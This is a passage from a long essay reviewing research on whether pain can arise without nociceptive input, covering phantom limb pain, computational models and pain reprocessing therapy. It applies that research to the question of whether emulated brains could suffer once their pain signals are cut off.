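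Hypnotic pain may also be a poor guide to the effects of ordinary expectation. Whalley cites a 1975 experiment in which the opioid blocker naloxone had no significant effect on hypnotic pain relief, although it weakens many placebo effects. Hypnotic suggestion and belief in a treatment therefore probably work at least partly through different mechanisms. Kang's volunteers had good reason to expect a shock but almost never felt one when none was given. Derbyshire's participants reported pain from an unheated probe, but it is hard to separate the effect of expectation from that of hypnosis.

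Even so, the hypnosis evidence suggests that at least a few people probably can feel pain without a painful stimulus. The brain scans are hard to explain if subjects only said they felt pain to comply with the suggestion, and people are less likely to mistake another sensation for a burn on the hand than for a headache. The remaining doubt is mainly whether dread could produce the same brain activity.

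### Working nerves and a lifetime of pain

"No stimulus" in these experiments means that the experimenter applied none. All the participants had working nociceptors, and none of the experiments recorded nociceptor activity. Nociceptors can fire in skin under an electrode, in a tense neck or in a hand held still in a scanner. Kiverstein and colleagues treat their steady background activity as part of how the body represents itself as intact. A defender of the bottom-up view can therefore accept that Derbyshire's participants were in pain and say that suggestion amplified a small amount of ordinary nociceptor activity. This isn't a very attractive explanation of a burning pain under a cold probe, but the scans don't exclude it.

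The participants had also felt pain throughout their lives, and suggestion may work by reviving what their brains had learned about how a burn or a headache feels. None of the experiments included people born unable to feel pain, whose brains may never have formed a model of it. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a brain could produce pain if it had never received a nociceptive signal. They are more relevant to a brain that has already produced pain and then stops receiving the signal.

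Results from healthy participants may even underestimate how often expectation alone would cause pain in such a brain. Their nerves kept signalling that nothing was wrong, which is presumably why they so rarely felt a pinprick they firmly expected. Damage to the nervous system can remove those signals. Kang and colleagues recount a case, published by Hoogenraad and others in 1994, of a 46-year-old man who had suffered a stroke in the right parietal cortex, an area that helps to process bodily sensation. With his eyes closed, he felt nothing when someone pricked his arm with a pin, but with his eyes open, he reported a burning pain and snatched the arm away when a pen-like object merely came near it.

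The weighted average would predict this if the stroke had made the signal from his arm nearly useless, because what he saw would then dominate the estimate. His quick withdrawal also makes it less likely that he reported pain only to be polite, though people pull back from threats that don't hurt. He is only one patient, and strokes can cause pain without any visible trigger. But his pain came when the object approached, and a real pin had caused no pain when he couldn't see it.

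## What happens to pain when sensory input is lost

When the nerves work, feeling nothing in a body part is good evidence that it is unharmed. Amputation and nerve injury remove that evidence, yet many people then have pain in the missing or numb part. On the inferential view, this happens because the brain goes on expecting pain when no signal corrects it, while the bottom-up view attributes the pain to damaged nerves firing by themselves.

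### A filter that tracks pain

Combining one expectation with one signal gives a single estimate of pain but doesn't specify what the brain should expect next. *A Computational Framework for Understanding the Impact of Prior Experiences on Pain* (Ramne and Sensinger, 2024) adds that prediction with a *Kalman filter*, which engineers use to track a changing quantity, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy readings. In this model, the filter tracks tissue damage on a scale from 0 to 10, and its running estimate is the pain the person feels.

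At each step the filter first makes a forecast:

$$\text{expected pain} = \hat{A} \times \text{previous pain} + \text{effect of any cue}$$

The persistence parameter, Â, is the brain's estimate of how long pain lasts. If Â is 0.9, the brain expects pain to lose a tenth of its strength at each step. If Â is 1, it expects the pain to stay the same, and if Â is 1.1, it expects the pain to get worse. A cue could be the sight of a hammer coming down on one's thumb.

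The filter then corrects the forecast with the signal from the nerves:

$$\text{felt pain} = \text{expected pain} + K\,(\text{signal} - \text{expected pain}), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

This is the precision-weighted average again, where *K* is the gain, *P* is the variance of the forecast and *R* is the variance of the noise in the signal.

A large *R* shrinks the gain, so pain stays close to the forecast. Suppose someone's pain was 5, Â and *P* are both 1, and the signal has just dropped to 0. If *R* is 0.8² (0.64), the gain is 0.61 and her pain falls to about 2. If *R* is 8², the gain is 0.015 and her pain is still 4.9. If *R* is 800², her pain stays at almost exactly 5.

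In the simplest version of the model, Ramne and Sensinger set Â by hand. They add a second Kalman filter that learns Â, and the strength of each cue, from the difference between expected and felt pain. If pain keeps fading faster than expected, the second filter lowers Â. As a check, they simulated 28 people who learned over 120 trials that one cue meant mild heat and another meant strong heat. In the simulation, the same heat then produced more pain after the cue for strong heat, much as it did for volunteers in an experiment by Jepma and others.

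Learning also depends on a usable signal. When the gain is close to zero, felt pain equals expected pain whatever happens in the body, so there is no error to learn from. Apart from random drift, a person with a badly damaged nerve keeps the estimate Â she had when the injury happened.

### Simulated nerve injuries

To simulate nerve injury, Ramne and Sensinger raised *R* while the tissue stayed healthy. They ran the learning filter from three starting values of Â. The last row of the table follows from how they generated the signal, but it is not in their article.

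| Â at the time of injury | *R* = 0.8² | *R* = 8² | *R* = 800² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Pain stays near 0 | Steady pain at a middle level | Pain tends to fall to 0 and stay there |
| 1.0 | Pain stays near 0 | Steady pain at a middle level | Pain varies widely |
| 1.1 | Pain stays near 0 | Steady pain at a middle level | Pain tends to stay high |
| Average signal from the healthy tissue | 0.6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

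With a good signal, the starting value of Â makes no difference, because the signal keeps correcting the forecast. At 8², the learning filter still works well enough to bring Â close to 1 from any starting point. At 800², the filter no longer works, so the outcome depends on what the person expected beforehand. At 80², the simulations showed a mixture of these two patterns. Ramne and Sensinger suggest that partial nerve damage might therefore cause monotonous, moderate pain, while complete loss might cause attacks of pain, constant severe pain or no pain at all. Nobody has yet compared these predictions with what patients report.

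The last row affects how the others should be read. Healthy tissue should produce a signal of 0, with noise on either side. But the scale runs from 0 to 10, so Ramne and Sensinger resampled any reading outside that range. The remaining noise in healthy tissue is therefore all above 0, and the more noise there is, the higher the average reading. The filter doesn't correct for this bias and treats the readings as accurate evidence of damage. In one simulation, pain gradually rises before any injury occurs.

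The simulated patients still receive input, from a nerve that fires at random and averages close to half its full strength. At 8², their steady pain is roughly what you would expect from that firing. This is a fair model of many damaged nerves, but a poor model of an emulation whose pain input has been disconnected, because the emulation would receive no signal at all.

### What earlier pain teaches the filter

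Ramne and Sensinger also gave their simulated people different histories of pain before raising *R* to 800². When the pain from each injury faded by only 1% per step, Â rose to about 1 and the risk of pain after the nerve injury was high. When it faded by 10% per step, Â settled at a lower value and the risk was lower. This matches the established finding that long-lasting pain before an amputation or similar loss is a risk factor for pain afterwards.

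In a third history, nothing painful ever happened. Â again ended up near 1, and the risk was higher than for people who had experienced short-lived pains. Ramne and Sensinger therefore predict that a lack of informative painful experience is also a risk factor, and that some brief pain before a nerve is cut might be protective. They call the second idea potentially controversial and say it needs testing.

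This prediction may result partly from the noise. If someone's pain is always exactly 0, the filter can't learn Â, since 0 times any Â is 0, and Â should drift around its starting value of 0.8. It probably rose to 1 because the redrawn readings gave even healthy tissue a faint signal that never faded. Real nerves may have similar background activity, but the prediction then depends on it.

All these results are simulations. Ramne and Sensinger did not fit the model to data from anyone with a nerve injury, and they had to choose *R* and several other values by hand. They also left out emotion, action and most of what happens to a signal on its way to the brain. The model shows that pain after nerve damage could arise this way, given suitable values.

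### Numbing the nerves of a missing leg

When Vaso, Adahan and colleagues studied amputees for *Peripheral nervous system origin of phantom limb pain* (2014), most researchers thought that phantom limb pain began in the brain, as the cortex reorganised after losing its input. One reason was that numbing the stump often fails to stop the pain.

Stray signals may also come from the dorsal root ganglia, small clusters beside the spinal cord that contain the cell bodies of the severed nerve fibres. An amputation leaves the ganglia in place, and most of these cells survive for decades. Recordings from animals show that they can fire spontaneously after the nerve is cut. *K+ Channels in Primary Afferents and Their Role in Nerve Injury-Induced Pain*, a review of such recordings, calls ongoing abnormal activity in peripheral nerves indispensable to this kind of pain. An anaesthetic in the stump can't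 stop impulses that start in the ganglia.

Vaso and colleagues therefore injected the local anaesthetic lidocaine higher up, in 31 people who had lost all or part of a leg. Some received it in the fluid of the lower spinal canal, some beside one or two ganglia, and eight had both injections, on different days.

| Treatment | People | Phantom pain gone | Phantom pain reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidocaine in the spinal canal | 11 | 11 | 0 |
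| Lidocaine beside a ganglion | 13 | 11 | 2 (by about 60% and 90%) |
| Dilute lidocaine beside the ganglia | 15 | 10 | 5 (by 50% to 95%) |

The relief usually came within minutes, even for a man who had lost his leg 30 years earlier. After the spinal injections, it wore off in a few hours. Three patients received repeated doses through a catheter and had no phantom pain during the treatment, which lasted up to 12 days. In most people the painless feeling of having a leg faded as well, and one complained that walking on his prosthesis now felt like walking "on a wooden leg".

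Cutting off the remaining input removed the pain, which should not have happened if the brain were producing it without any input. Vaso and colleagues also have good evidence that the lidocaine acted on the nerves and not on the brain. One man who had lost both legs had pain in both phantoms. An injection on the right stopped only the pain on the right, and a week later an injection on the left stopped only the pain on the left. A drug circulating in the blood would have affected both sides. Moving the needle near a ganglion often made the phantom pain flare up briefly, as one would expect if the pain came from there.

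Expectation explains little of the relief. Before the lidocaine, the 13 people in the main ganglion group received injections of saline and a contrast dye. Doctors also sometimes told them that an injection would relieve their pain and then gave them nothing. Hardly anyone reported a change. Doctors usually gave the lidocaine without warning.

However, no group received only placebo injections, and the staff knew what they were injecting. The evidence that the pain comes from the ganglia rather than the stump is also weaker than the evidence that it comes from the nerves in general. The evidence for the ganglia is mainly the effect of dilute lidocaine, which should be too weak to block impulses passing through from the stump but strong enough to stop new ones from starting in a ganglion. Those 15 people received it mixed with a steroid and had no separate control injections.

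A study by Haroutounian and others from the same year supports the same conclusion. Srinivasa Raja and Matthias Ringkamp describe it in IASP's *A Sore Spot*. All 14 patients had constant pain from an injured nerve or widespread nerve disease, and a nerve block removed it completely in every one. Intravenous lidocaine had only a small effect, even though it raised the drug's level in the blood to 8.5 times the level after the block. This study had no placebo group either, but a placebo would be unlikely to relieve pain completely in every patient.

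### Why firing may not be enough

The psychologist Martin Diers, in IASP's *Phantom limb pain*, points to amputees who have spontaneous input from their severed nerves but no phantom pain. If he is right, this input may be necessary but not sufficient for the pain, and something in the spinal cord or brain could determine whether it hurts. He thinks peripheral and central causes may work together. *Effects of neuromodulation techniques on pain and depression*, a later meta-analysis, similarly describes spontaneous input as contributing to both prediction errors and a loss of inhibition in the brain.

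Blocks can also trigger phantom pain. *Development of Phantom Limb Pain after Femoral Nerve Block* (Siddiqui, Sifonios and colleagues, 2014) describes a 29-year-old amputee whose phantom pain began after doctors numbed a nerve in his thigh. Other amputees' phantom pain has returned after spinal anaesthesia. Vaso and colleagues call this rare and suspect that the spinal injections briefly irritated the nerve cells.

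The inferential view can explain these cases if the block removed signals that had been counteracting an expectation of pain. Gate control theory can also explain them, because numbing the thigh would stop touch signals from the stump, which help close the gate, while the ganglia above the block went on firing. There are too few cases to tell which explanation is right.

The blocks also don't resolve Melzack's original puzzle, because signals from the ganglia can't explain pain felt below a complete break in the spinal cord.

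### Can the filter explain the relief?

Ramne and Sensinger's model can fit Vaso's result only if random nerve firing sustains the pain. In the simulated patient with *R* at 8² and Â at 1, this firing keeps pain at a middle level. If an anaesthetic silences the nerve and the filter treats the zeros as readings, her pain should halve about every 14 steps. This estimate assumes that Â stays fixed and uses the simpler model's default noise. The steps have no set length in minutes, so the speed of the real patients' relief neither supports nor contradicts the estimate.

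The result is similar for a patient who expects her pain to get worse, with Â fixed at 1.1. The forecast becomes more uncertain until the gain settles at about 0.17, however large *R* is. Random firing then holds her pain at around 9.5. If the firing stopped, her pain would shrink by about 9% per step, even though she expects it to grow.

Pain outlasts its input when Â is 1 and *R* is 800². The gain is then below a thousandth, so silencing the nerve should make almost no difference. The block helped Vaso's patients, so few if any of them can have been in this state.

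Perhaps the brain treats a blocked nerve as giving no reading instead of a reading of zero. Its prediction would then continue without input, and pain would fade only if Â is below 1. This would also fit Vaso's patients, but only if their brains had been predicting all along that the pain would fade, and new nerve firing kept renewing it. In either case, the inferential view can describe how the brain turns the firing into pain, but a self-sustaining prediction can't be the main cause of these patients' pain.

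The inferential view also has trouble explaining why the fake injections failed. With such a poor signal from the limb, a doctor's promise of relief should strongly affect phantom pain, but it had almost no effect. A defender could reply that the patients had only a few minutes to respond, and that one sentence creates only a weak expectation after years of pain.

Treatments that restore input don't clearly separate the views. According to Ramne and Sensinger, reliable signals from the limb should lower *R* and let the brain infer that nothing is wrong. They mention electrical stimulation and surgery that connects the severed nerves to new targets. Martinez, DeMartino and colleagues (2024), in *Peripheral Nerve Blocks as a Predictor of Nerve Reconstruction Success*, report that such surgery significantly reduces phantom pain. But a cut nerve with nothing to connect to sprouts into a tangle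 called a neuroma, which can fire by itself, so the surgery may help by preventing neuromas.

Mirror therapy would be a cleaner test of the predictive-processing model because it doesn't act directly on the nerves. The patient watches a reflection of the intact limb where the missing one would be. In the model, this visual cue can lower the brain's prediction of pain. The therapy seems to help some people, but researchers dispute how well it works and why.

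### Neuropathic pain in a woman born unable to feel pain

Ramne and Sensinger's prediction about painless lives is hard to test because hardly anyone has lived one. *Case Report* (Wheeler, Lee and colleagues, 2015) describes a woman who came close. She was born without working Nav1.7 channels and had felt no pain from burns and fractures. Her labour was painless too, and around the time she gave birth, her pelvis broke in several places, which nobody noticed for two months. Bleeding had also put pressure on a nerve root in her lower back.

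Four months after the birth, she reported constant buzzing and electric shocks in both legs and a vice-like squeezing in her pelvis when she walked. Her feet had become much less sensitive to touch. The lightest filament she could feel on her right foot pressed with a force of 0.04 grams before the pregnancy and 0.65 grams afterwards. Six years later she still had the symptoms, which she rated between 0 and 4 out of 10.

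It isn't obvious that what she feels is pain. She never described it as sharp or burning, and someone who has never been in pain may not use the word as others do. In a test four years before the injury, when she supposedly couldn't feel pain, she called a 48°C probe on her right foot "painfully hot". Wheeler and colleagues reply that she now says her hip and pelvis "hurt" and went to a pain clinic for help, so the sensations clearly bothered her, and that she also began to mention headaches, backaches and period pains. Her experience probably meets the IASP definition of pain.

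If so, the case weakens the inferential view's defence that people born without nociceptive signals have never learned what pain is. This woman's brain seems to have produced pain without that learning. Her broken pelvis didn't hurt at first, and the pain she eventually felt probably came from the damaged nerve, which suggests that she had been able to feel pain but had lacked the signal.

Her case fits the bottom-up view well, since an injured nerve can fire through other channels. Mice that lack both Nav1.7 and Nav1.8 still develop neuropathic pain normally. Her case also fits Ramne and Sensinger's prediction, but one patient can't show that a painless life raises the risk. For that, researchers would need to know how many people like her injure a nerve and feel no pain. *Arthropathy-related pain in a patient with congenital impairment of pain sensation* (Yamada, Yuan and colleagues, 2016)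 describes another person with an inherited loss of pain sensation who had pain, this time from joint disease. Doctors are more likely to publish such cases than ones in which the patient has no pain.

### Changing what people believe about their back

Chronic back pain is a different test of predictive-processing accounts, because most patients' nerves are intact. If an expectation of harm helps keep the pain going, changing the expectation should reduce it. Hechler and colleagues suggested treating chronic pain by helping patients find other explanations for harmless sensations. They also thought patients may produce the sensations they fear, for example by tensing or rubbing their stomach.

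Pain reprocessing therapy applies a similar idea by teaching patients that their pain is a false alarm from the brain and that their back is not in danger. In *Effect of Pain Reprocessing Therapy vs Placebo and Usual Care*, Ashar, Gordon and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 151 people with back pain, which had lasted ten years on average, to three groups. The therapy group had an hour with a doctor, who discussed the likely causes of their pain, and eight hours with a therapist over four weeks. They practised reinterpreting what they felt while sitting and moving in ways they feared. The placebo group received an injection they knew was only saline, and the third group continued their usual care.

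| Average pain (0 to 10) | Therapy | Known placebo | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| After treatment | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| One year later | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Share rating pain 0 or 1 after treatment | 66% | 20% | 10% |

These effects are very large for a psychological treatment. More than half of the therapy group were still free or nearly free of pain after five years, according to *Pain Reprocessing Therapy Reduces Chronic Back Pain for Years, Study Finds* (Behounek, 2026), an article from Ashar's university.

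The trial is good evidence that the treatment as a whole reduces the pain people report, but it is less clear that the change in beliefs was responsible. People who came to believe less strongly that pain means injury had less pain later, but early relief also predicted a later change in beliefs, which makes sense because someone whose back has stopped hurting has less reason to think it is damaged. In a further analysis, *Reattribution to Mind-Brain Processes and Recovery From Chronic Back Pain* (Ashar, Lumley and colleagues, 2023) found that relief went along with attributing the pain to the mind or brain, which also leaves open whether the change in beliefs caused the relief. The therapy also got people moving again and dealt with stress and difficult emotions, and either could have helped by relaxing tense muscles.

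Reporting bias is a serious worry here because patients rated their pain after experts in the method had spent nine hours teaching them that it was a false alarm. The placebo group got two videos and one injection they knew was inert. Brain scans give some independent support. When a device stretched the patients' backs, the therapy reduced activity in parts of the prefrontal and cingulate cortex compared with placebo, but the differences were small (*p* = 0.03 and 0.04, in one-sided tests for a decrease).

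The patients were also mostly well educated and active, with mild to moderate pain, so people with worse pain may benefit less. *Telehealth and Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy-Based Treatments for High-Impact Chronic Pain* (2025) reports a trial with 2,331 patients whose pain seriously limited their lives. According to Epocrates' *Telehealth and online CBT improved outcomes in chronic pain*, after three months pain had fallen by at least 30% in 32% of those who worked with a health coach, 27% of those who used an online programme and 21% of those with usual care. Far fewer people reached this target than became almost free of pain in the first trial, even though it is much easier to reach. The trials differed in both treatments and patients, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the gap. Ashar told Behounek that the first trial's patients were too similar to one another and that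 its control group could have been better. He has run a second trial to address both problems but has not yet published the results.

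## What the accounts imply for an emulated brain

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), the philosopher Anders Sandberg proposes judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with real ones, so if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's tail. BioEdge quotes his working assumption that "any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original system". In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says these animals could be spared pain by giving them virtual painkillers or by leaving pain systems out of the software. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he says a virtual painkiller could be much better than a real one because "You literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain."

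Removing the signal from a pinched tail would probably prevent pain in a healthy emulated mouse. The mouse has no reason to expect a pinch, so without the signal, all the accounts predict little or no pain. Removing such signals is riskier for an animal or person whose brain already expected pain when it was scanned. Leaving out the pain systems is more drastic, and it is unclear what an operator would delete, since no brain region processes only pain.

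### How far brain emulation has come

No one has faithfully emulated any animal's whole nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, and none of the models they rated did well on every measure. Simulations of the roundworm *C. elegans* with a virtual body reproduce a few basic behaviours. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 simplified fruit fly neurons, connected to a virtual body that walks to food, grooms and eats. The model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and its listed senses do not include nociception. In *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, 许 (2026) reports from a neuroscience conference on a newer model that links the fly's neurons to 96 leg muscles and thousands of bristles and other receptors. For mice, the University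 of Electro-Communications (2025) announced a simulation of the whole cortex with 9 million neurons, and Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows it at rest. The simulation can't be a copy of one particular mouse, because the largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail by 2025 was a cubic millimetre. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, write that modelling all 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach". Stanford researchers plan a "digital twin" of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

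### The argument in steps

The case against relying on Sandberg's painkiller goes like this:

1. Pain is the output of the brain's generative model of the body.
2. A faithful emulation copies that model.
3. The model's output can indicate a threat when no nociceptive signal arrives.
4. Removing the signal therefore doesn't guarantee that the emulation is free of pain.

The conclusion is modest, since it says nothing about how often an emulation would be in pain or how badly.

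The claim that pain is the output of a model is the inferential view itself, and the evidence for it is mixed. Even someone who accepts that the brain uses a model could deny that the model can indicate a threat without a signal. A spreadsheet that calculates a bill by multiplying price by quantity is a model, and it shows zero when the quantity is zero. If expectation multiplies the nociceptive signal, as in the simplest version of Melzack and Wall's gate, the brain's model would likewise produce no pain without a signal. The argument therefore depends mostly on its third step.

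### Would the copy include the expectation?

The second step is true by definition if a faithful emulation must share the original brain's causal structure, as Sandberg requires in a passage quoted in *Can software suffer?* (2014). In practice, it may be hard to know whether an emulation meets this standard.

Emulating a brain takes more than a map of its wiring. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that such a map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay. One well-known fly model gives every neuron the same properties and sets each connection's strength to the number of synapses times a constant. This can work for simple behaviours because fly brains are much alike and their wiring determines much of what they do. Learning matters more in the mammalian cortex, so if someone has learned over many years to expect back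 pain, a copy made from the wiring alone could easily miss that expectation.

Most current models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. These include the brain's own opioids. *Neurobiologists Hack Brain Circuits Tied to Placebo Pain Relief* (Scientific Frontline, 2026) describes how expectation relieves pain through these opioids. An emulation without them might therefore contain the patient's expectation of pain but lack the normal way of reducing that pain.

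An inaccurate emulation isn't necessarily safer than an accurate one. Sandberg warns in Live Science that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that we would have a duty to look after. Strokes can cause lasting pain in people who had none before, and scanning errors might have a similar effect in an emulation.

Lifelike behaviour doesn't prove that an emulation copies a brain faithfully. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues connected the wiring of a roundworm to the virtual body of a fly. They trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the virtual fly walked like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the walking must have come from the training. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate her style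 without copying the processes in her brain. Such a model might describe her back pain exactly as she would. For the same reason, an emulation's report that it feels no pain is weak evidence unless its internal activity also matches the original brain's.

### Has anyone felt pain without a signal?

The evidence for the third step is only suggestive, because the people who reported pain from an unheated probe or a nonexistent current all had working nerves.

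Vaso and colleagues injected lidocaine near amputees' spinal nerves, which is the closest human equivalent of cutting an emulation's input. The injections removed phantom pain in most patients and reduced it in the rest, which supports Sandberg's proposal. The result also suggests that an amputee's phantom pain might not carry over to an emulation of the brain alone, because the nerve cells that seemed to cause the pain lie beside the spinal cord and would not be included.

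These results are no guarantee, however. The longest treatment lasted 12 days, so nobody knows what happens to such a brain after years without input. In rare cases, a nerve block has also set off phantom pain.

### Silence and missing input

Suppose an emulation copies someone with chronic back pain, whose brain expects a pain of 60 out of 100 (SD 10), and the operator cuts the nociceptive input. On the inferential view, what happens next depends on how the emulated brain interprets the lack of input.

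If the brain treats the silence as a reliable reading of zero (SD 2), the reading is 25 times as precise as the expectation, and the emulation feels a pain of about 2. If the brain treats it as an unreliable reading (SD 10), the two count equally and the emulation feels 30. If the brain treats it as no reading at all, the estimate stays at 60. The table also includes a copy of someone who expects almost no pain.

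| How the brain treats the silence | Pain if it expects 60 (SD 10) | Pain if it expects 2 (SD 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable reading of zero (SD 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Unreliable reading of zero (SD 10) | 30 | 1 |
| No reading | 60 | 2 |

How much a reading changes the pain depends on how precise it is relative to the expectation. If years of pain have made the patient's expectation as precise as the reading, so that both have an SD of 2, even the reliable reading of zero lowers the pain only to 30.

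If the brain counts each unreliable zero as new evidence about a back whose condition isn't changing, the pain drops from 30 to 20 after the second reading and to about 5 after the tenth. But a dead line gives the same zero every time, and a brain that has learned this should count all the zeros as a single reading. With no reading, the pain stays at 60 only if the brain expects it to last. In a model like Ramne and Sensinger's, if the brain expects pain to lose a tenth of its strength at each step, the pain would fall from 60 to about 21 after ten steps.

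The operator can't choose between these outcomes by adjusting the nociceptive input alone. Whether she silences the incoming fibres or deletes them, the neurons they used to excite receive no impulses. The brain would need other evidence, such as touch, warmth and whether the back moves when it should, to distinguish a safe back from a disconnected one. People born unable to feel pain usually have this other evidence, and their injuries don't hurt, but most of them have never had nociceptive signals. An amputee loses touch, warmth and movement along with nociception.

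This suggests that what else the operator removes matters a great deal. An emulation that loses only nociception but still receives normal signals from a healthy virtual body should be close to the first row of the table. Kang's volunteers were in a similar position when they expected a shock and felt nothing, and they almost never reported one. An emulation with no body is closer to the last row.

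### Which emulations are at risk

The value for a brain that expects no pain stays near zero in every row, so the risk is mostly to copies of people and animals in chronic pain. Such copies may be common among early emulations. Scanning a brain in enough detail will probably destroy it, so the first human volunteers may be people who are already dying, and many of them will be in pain. Researchers who want to study chronic pain in software would also have a reason to scan animals that have it.

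Fear could put other emulations at risk. If a healthy woman's emulation starts up and can't feel its legs, it might reasonably conclude that something terrible has happened to them. If this raises the expected pain from 2 to 40 and no sensory reading corrects it, the emulation feels 40. The problem is worst for an emulation without a body, which has more to fear and less evidence that it is safe. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* argues that an emulated brain would need a virtual body and surroundings to function properly.

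### What each view predicts

The other views differ from the inferential view on what happens when the operator cuts the emulation's input and on where she should look for problems.

| View | Prediction when nociceptive input stops | Where pain or distress might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential | Pain stops if the brain treats the silence as reliable evidence of safety, and may continue if it does not | Strong expectations of harm, especially without a body |
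| Embodied | Pain may continue while the virtual body is inflamed or under stress; with no body, it is unclear whether there can be pain | Hormones, immune activity and the nerves that regulate the organs |
| Bottom-up | Pain stops if no cell further along the pathway is firing by itself | Stray firing in an emulated spinal cord or thalamus |
| Evaluative | The sensation probably stops, but distress and mistaken reports of pain may continue | Emotional appraisal and decisions about what to report |

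The bottom-up view is the most reassuring, but only if the operator silences the actual source of the signals. Silencing a virtual body's nociceptors is not enough if an injured nerve root is still firing. She could check every emulated cell for stray impulses, which no doctor can do in a patient.

Kiverstein and colleagues argue that hormones and immune cells are part of pain. If this embodied view is right, an emulation that leaves them out might be incapable of full human pain. In an emulation that includes them, cutting the nociceptive input would leave much of the system unchanged. An emulated body with high levels of stress hormones, for example, would still be responding to a threat.

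The evaluative view is mainly about how expectation affects pain that has a stimulus, so its row in the table extrapolates from that view. It most naturally implies that without a nociceptive signal, there is no sensation to evaluate. An emulation could still dread pain, or report pain because it has learned to answer that way. Dread is itself unpleasant, and Ars Technica points out that Sandberg's painkiller would protect an animal from suffering only if pain were the only source of it.

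### Whether an emulation feels anything

These predictions are about what the emulation's brain does and leave open whether software can feel anything. Someone who thinks it can't may read "pain" in the table as "the state that would be pain in the original person". This doesn't affect the argument about missing signals, except on the embodied view, where the lack of a living body may be a reason to doubt both that argument and software's ability to feel.

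Sandberg doesn't expect people to agree on whether software can suffer, and thinks we should assume it can, to be safe. He would accept some evidence that a particular emulation isn't conscious, such as electrical activity that looked nothing like the real animal's.

Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* argues that people assume intelligence and consciousness go together because of biases such as taking humans as the standard for everything. This objection is strongest against claims that chatbots are conscious, since chatbots can do clever things without being built like a brain. It is weaker against claims about an emulation, because the case for an emulation's consciousness rests on its having the same internal organisation as a person's brain.

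The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley use a thought experiment from David Chalmers to develop that case. Surgeons replace a woman's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job, until her whole brain is artificial. If her experience of a red apple changed greatly along the way, the surgeons could switch the responsible part back and forth between neurons and chips, and her experience would change each time. Yet she would notice nothing, because her brain would work exactly as before. Saad and Bradley find this implausible and conclude that the artificial brain's experiences, if it has any, are much like those she had before the surgery.

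With the qualification "if it has any", the argument supports the claim that a conscious copy of a brain in pain would also be in pain, but it doesn't show that the copy is conscious. It also does little to rule out small differences, since she might well fail to notice them.

### Supplying signals of safety

If the danger comes from missing evidence, the operator could supply it by giving the emulation a healthy virtual body that responds normally to touch and movement, in quiet surroundings. In the worked example, this would replace "no reading" with a reliable reading of zero and lower the pain from 60 to 2. On Kiverstein and colleagues' account, the nociceptors should also produce the steady background activity found in healthy tissue, because complete silence would itself be a sign that something is wrong.

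Signals have to be more precise to overcome a more precise expectation. If the expectation is 60 with an SD of 10, the reading of zero needs an SD of about 3 or less to bring the pain below 5. If the expectation has an SD of 5, the reading needs an SD of about 1.5 or less.

This might not work as neatly as the formula implies. Mirror therapy is a similar attempt to show the brain a healthy limb, and researchers dispute how well it works. An emulation that knows it is an emulation may also realise that somebody made up the signals. A clear X-ray did not reassure Tabor and Burr's patient with the painful knee, and an X-ray is better evidence than a sensation an engineer programmed. But if the expectation is not a conscious belief, as Casser and Clarke's account suggests, the signals might work even on an emulation that knows where they come from.

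This remedy loses the least fidelity because it leaves the copied brain alone, but it gives the emulation false information about its body. A copy of a woman with arthritis would wake up with good knees, so doctors couldn't use it to predict how she would respond to a treatment for arthritis. A virtual body that never sends nociceptive signals also can't warn the emulation about injuries. The virtual body can be designed not to break, but the emulation might learn habits that would be dangerous if it ever controlled a robot.

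### Weakening expectations of harm

The operator could instead change the expectation, either by making it less precise or by lowering the expected pain. In the formula, making it less precise helps only if there is a signal. With an unreliable zero reading (SD 10), raising the expectation's SD from 10 to 40 cuts the pain from 30 to about 4. Without a reading, there is nothing to average the expectation with, so the pain stays at 60 however vague the expectation is. The operator then has to lower the expected pain itself.

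One option is to treat the emulation's pain with methods that work on people. In Ashar and colleagues' trial, patients who learned to see their back pain as a false alarm reported much less of it. Therapy changes the emulation as it would have changed the original person, so the emulation loses little fidelity. But therapy is slow and doesn't help everyone, and the emulation may be in pain until it works.

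Editing the software directly would be faster, but no one knows what to edit. The "60" in the example stands for something spread over many connections, which probably also store memories of the injury and habits of caution. Changing those connections could make a careful person reckless. That would be a serious loss for someone who hoped to survive as the emulation, and it would make the emulation less useful for research on chronic pain.

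A virtual drug might be a safer compromise. Real painkillers act on more than incoming signals. MIT's *Improve anesthesia focus neuroscience and nociception experts urge* notes that ketamine acts both on peripheral nerve cells and on neurons in the cortex. In Stanford Medicine's *Pain is unpleasant and now scientists have identified the set of responsible neurons* (2019), the neuroscientist Grégory Scherrer says that patients on opioids often still feel the pain but find it less bothersome. He hopes to get the same effect by targeting a group of cells in the amygdala. An operator could imitate either drug, but only in an emulation that includes the relevant receptors, which most current models don't. The drug would make the emulation less faithful, much as medication alters a person, but only until the operator stopped it.

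Saad and Bradley discuss bolder changes. An engineer might give an emulation an artificial form of pain asymbolia, so that it could recognise pain without minding it. Or she might compress the scale of unpleasantness, so that the worst stimulus caused only a mild pain. They acknowledge that their reason for thinking an emulation feels what a person feels depends on the two working in the same way. The more the engineer changes, the less she can infer from human experience about whether the change has worked.

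### Monitoring for suffering

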